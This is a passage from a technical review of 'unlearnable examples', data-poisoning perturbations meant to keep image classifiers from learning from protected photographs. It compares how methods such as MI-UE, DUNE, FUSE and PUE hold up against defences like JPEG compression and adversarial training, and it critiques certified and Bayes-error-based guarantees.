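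| 8/255 | 85.10% | 70.56% | 75.72% (EntF) |

REM and SEM lose most of their effect when the adversarial training radius exceeds half their perturbation budget, and EntF barely affects ordinary training. MI-UE works against both ordinary training and adversarial training at these larger radii. It lowers accuracy by 42 points at a radius of 6/255 and by 14.5 points at 8/255, its full budget.

A trainer can avoid all this by using another defence. JPEG compression at quality 20 gave 85.26% accuracy, 1.3 points below training on clean images compressed the same way, and AVATAR gave 86.18%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but note that these defences also lower accuracy on clean data. MI-UE's noise stays within the same 8/255 limit as the older poisons, and JPEG seems to remove it just as easily.

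ARMOR has a narrower aim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list it among poisons that resist image transformations and say it emphasises robustness to data augmentation. Ordinary augmentation was already the weakest family of defences, so resisting it does not solve the poisoner's main problem. Resisting UEraser's stronger augmentations would matter more. AUE partly achieved this by building strong augmentations into the poison, which held UEraser to 63.2%.

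### What would a fair test include?

The highest accuracy any defence reaches is a better measure of a poison's protection than the average across defences, because a trainer with some clean test images can train several networks and keep the best. Against DUNE, the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 67.97%. It is 86.18% against MI-UE, and against FUSE it is 54.56% when training from scratch or 86.24% with CLIP. DUNE also reports an average accuracy of 23.29% over seven defences and ordinary training, compared with 39.58% for CUDA, the next best poison.

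In Zhu and colleagues' own comparison, the best defence reaches 86.18% on MI-UE, 88.55% on SEM and more than 90% on several other poisons. Better poison design does help the attacker, but only slightly when the trainer can choose the defence.

The defences also need to work properly in the test. In the DUNE paper, D-VAE restored accuracy to only 75.44% on EM and 72.93% on LSP, while the D-VAE paper reported more than 91% on both. If D-VAE was running below its usual strength, the 39.84% for DUNE may be too low as well. A defence's failure on a new poison is more credible when the same test first reproduces its known results on older ones.

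Adapting the defence matters just as much. Cai and colleagues tested FUSE against published defences but designed none using knowledge of how FUSE works. Neither their paper nor the DUNE paper tests a purifier trained on leaked pairs, as BridgePure is, although anyone with access to FUSE's generator could make such pairs quickly. A poisoner who publishes a protection tool has to expect others to use it to make pairs and train a purifier.

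The FUSE and DUNE papers cite each other, but neither tests the other's poison. Every figure for the three new poisons therefore comes from the people who designed them. This is a reason for caution, because UEraser's accuracy on AR ranged from 46% to 93% depending on who ran the test.

### Can a poisoner guarantee that data is unlearnable?

Experiments can cover only the defences someone has thought of, so two groups have looked for mathematical limits on what a trainer can achieve.

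*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies an upper limit on the clean test accuracy of networks close to a surrogate that the poisoner trains on the poisoned data. The certificate covers networks of the same design as the surrogate whose parameters lie within a chosen L2 distance $\eta$ of the surrogate's parameters $\hat\theta$, with random Gaussian noise added to them. The limit holds for a stated share of these noisy networks rather than all of them.

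It relies on a property of Gaussian noise. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies of the surrogate have an accuracy of at most $a$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. After moving the centre of the noise by up to $\eta$, the share is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\eta/\sigma\big)$$

For example, if 84% of the noisy copies are at most 20% accurate, at least half of the copies will still be at most 20% accurate after a move of one standard deviation.

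This could protect against a trainer who makes small adjustments to a network already trained on the poison. It does not cover a trainer who starts from different random values, uses another design or compresses the images first, because training would probably end far from $\hat\theta$. In their survey, Zhang, Chen and colleagues classify the method as white-box, meaning it assumes access to the model it is meant to stop.

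Cai and colleagues tested this poison, called PUE, against a low-pass filter. On CIFAR-100, the filter raised accuracy from 2.62% to 56.23%, compared with 63.20% for clean images filtered the same way. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy only from 10.62% to 23.60%, but JPEG compression at quality 10 raised it to 54.84%. These results don't contradict the certificate, because a trainer who filters or compresses the images is outside the family it covers.

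Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to avoid any assumption about the trainer. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_{c}\,p(c\mid x)\Big]$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an example $x$ belongs to class $c$. It is zero if every example has an unambiguous label, and positive if examples of different classes look alike.

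Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so the method estimates them from neighbouring images:

$$\hat{p}(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\ y_j=c}s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{k\ne i}s(x_k,x_i)}$$

where $s$ measures similarity. If most of the weight around an image comes from other dogs, "dog" gets a high probability. The poisoner then changes the images by gradient ascent, within 8/255, to raise the estimated error. For colour photographs, a ResNet-18 supplies the features for measuring similarity.

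The theorem guarantees that, with small enough steps, this procedure never lowers the estimate. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, and a network trained only on the altered images reached 28.12% accuracy. The method's most unusual result is that adding its images to a clean half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68%, while adding EM's images raised it to 92.51%. Adding FUSE's images to a clean half barely changed accuracy, which was 92.28% with them and 92.42% without.

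Adversarial training on a fully poisoned dataset reached 74.5% accuracy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compare this with ordinary training on clean data, which reaches about 95%. Adversarial training usually reaches about 85% on clean data, so the poison probably accounts for only around ten points of the roughly 20-point gap. They tested no other defence.

### Why the Bayes error does not settle the matter

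The Bayes error of the altered images limits accuracy on those images, but the trainer cares about accuracy on clean ones. Suppose the examples of two classes lie around −1 and +1 on a line, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a boundary at zero separates them almost perfectly. A poisoner moves every example 0.9 towards the other class. The classes now centre on −0.1 and +0.1, and even the best classifier misclassifies $\Phi(-1)=15.9\%$ of the altered examples. But the best boundary is still zero, so a classifier trained on the altered data is almost perfect on clean data.

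In OPS, by contrast, the altered pixel makes the images trivial to classify, so their Bayes error is close to zero, yet a network trained on them does badly on clean images. Raising the Bayes error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. The drop to 28.12% is also much larger than an estimated error of 24.53% would explain. Changes that mix classes in a ResNet-18's features may mislead networks in much the same way as TAP or EntF.

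The estimate also differs from the true Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve. People can still recognise the animal in an altered photograph, so the true Bayes error must remain low. The estimate rises because the altered images have moved closer together in the features of one ResNet-18. Another network, or the same network after purification, may separate them again.

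If the poisoner could raise the true Bayes error, no purifier that works from the altered image alone could lower it, because processing an image cannot add information about its label. This would be a strong guarantee, but only for altered images. Raising the Bayes error also conflicts with the owner's other aim of keeping the photographs recognisable. PUE's certificate avoids this conflict by covering only networks near its surrogate, but purification can lead training to a network the certificate does not cover.
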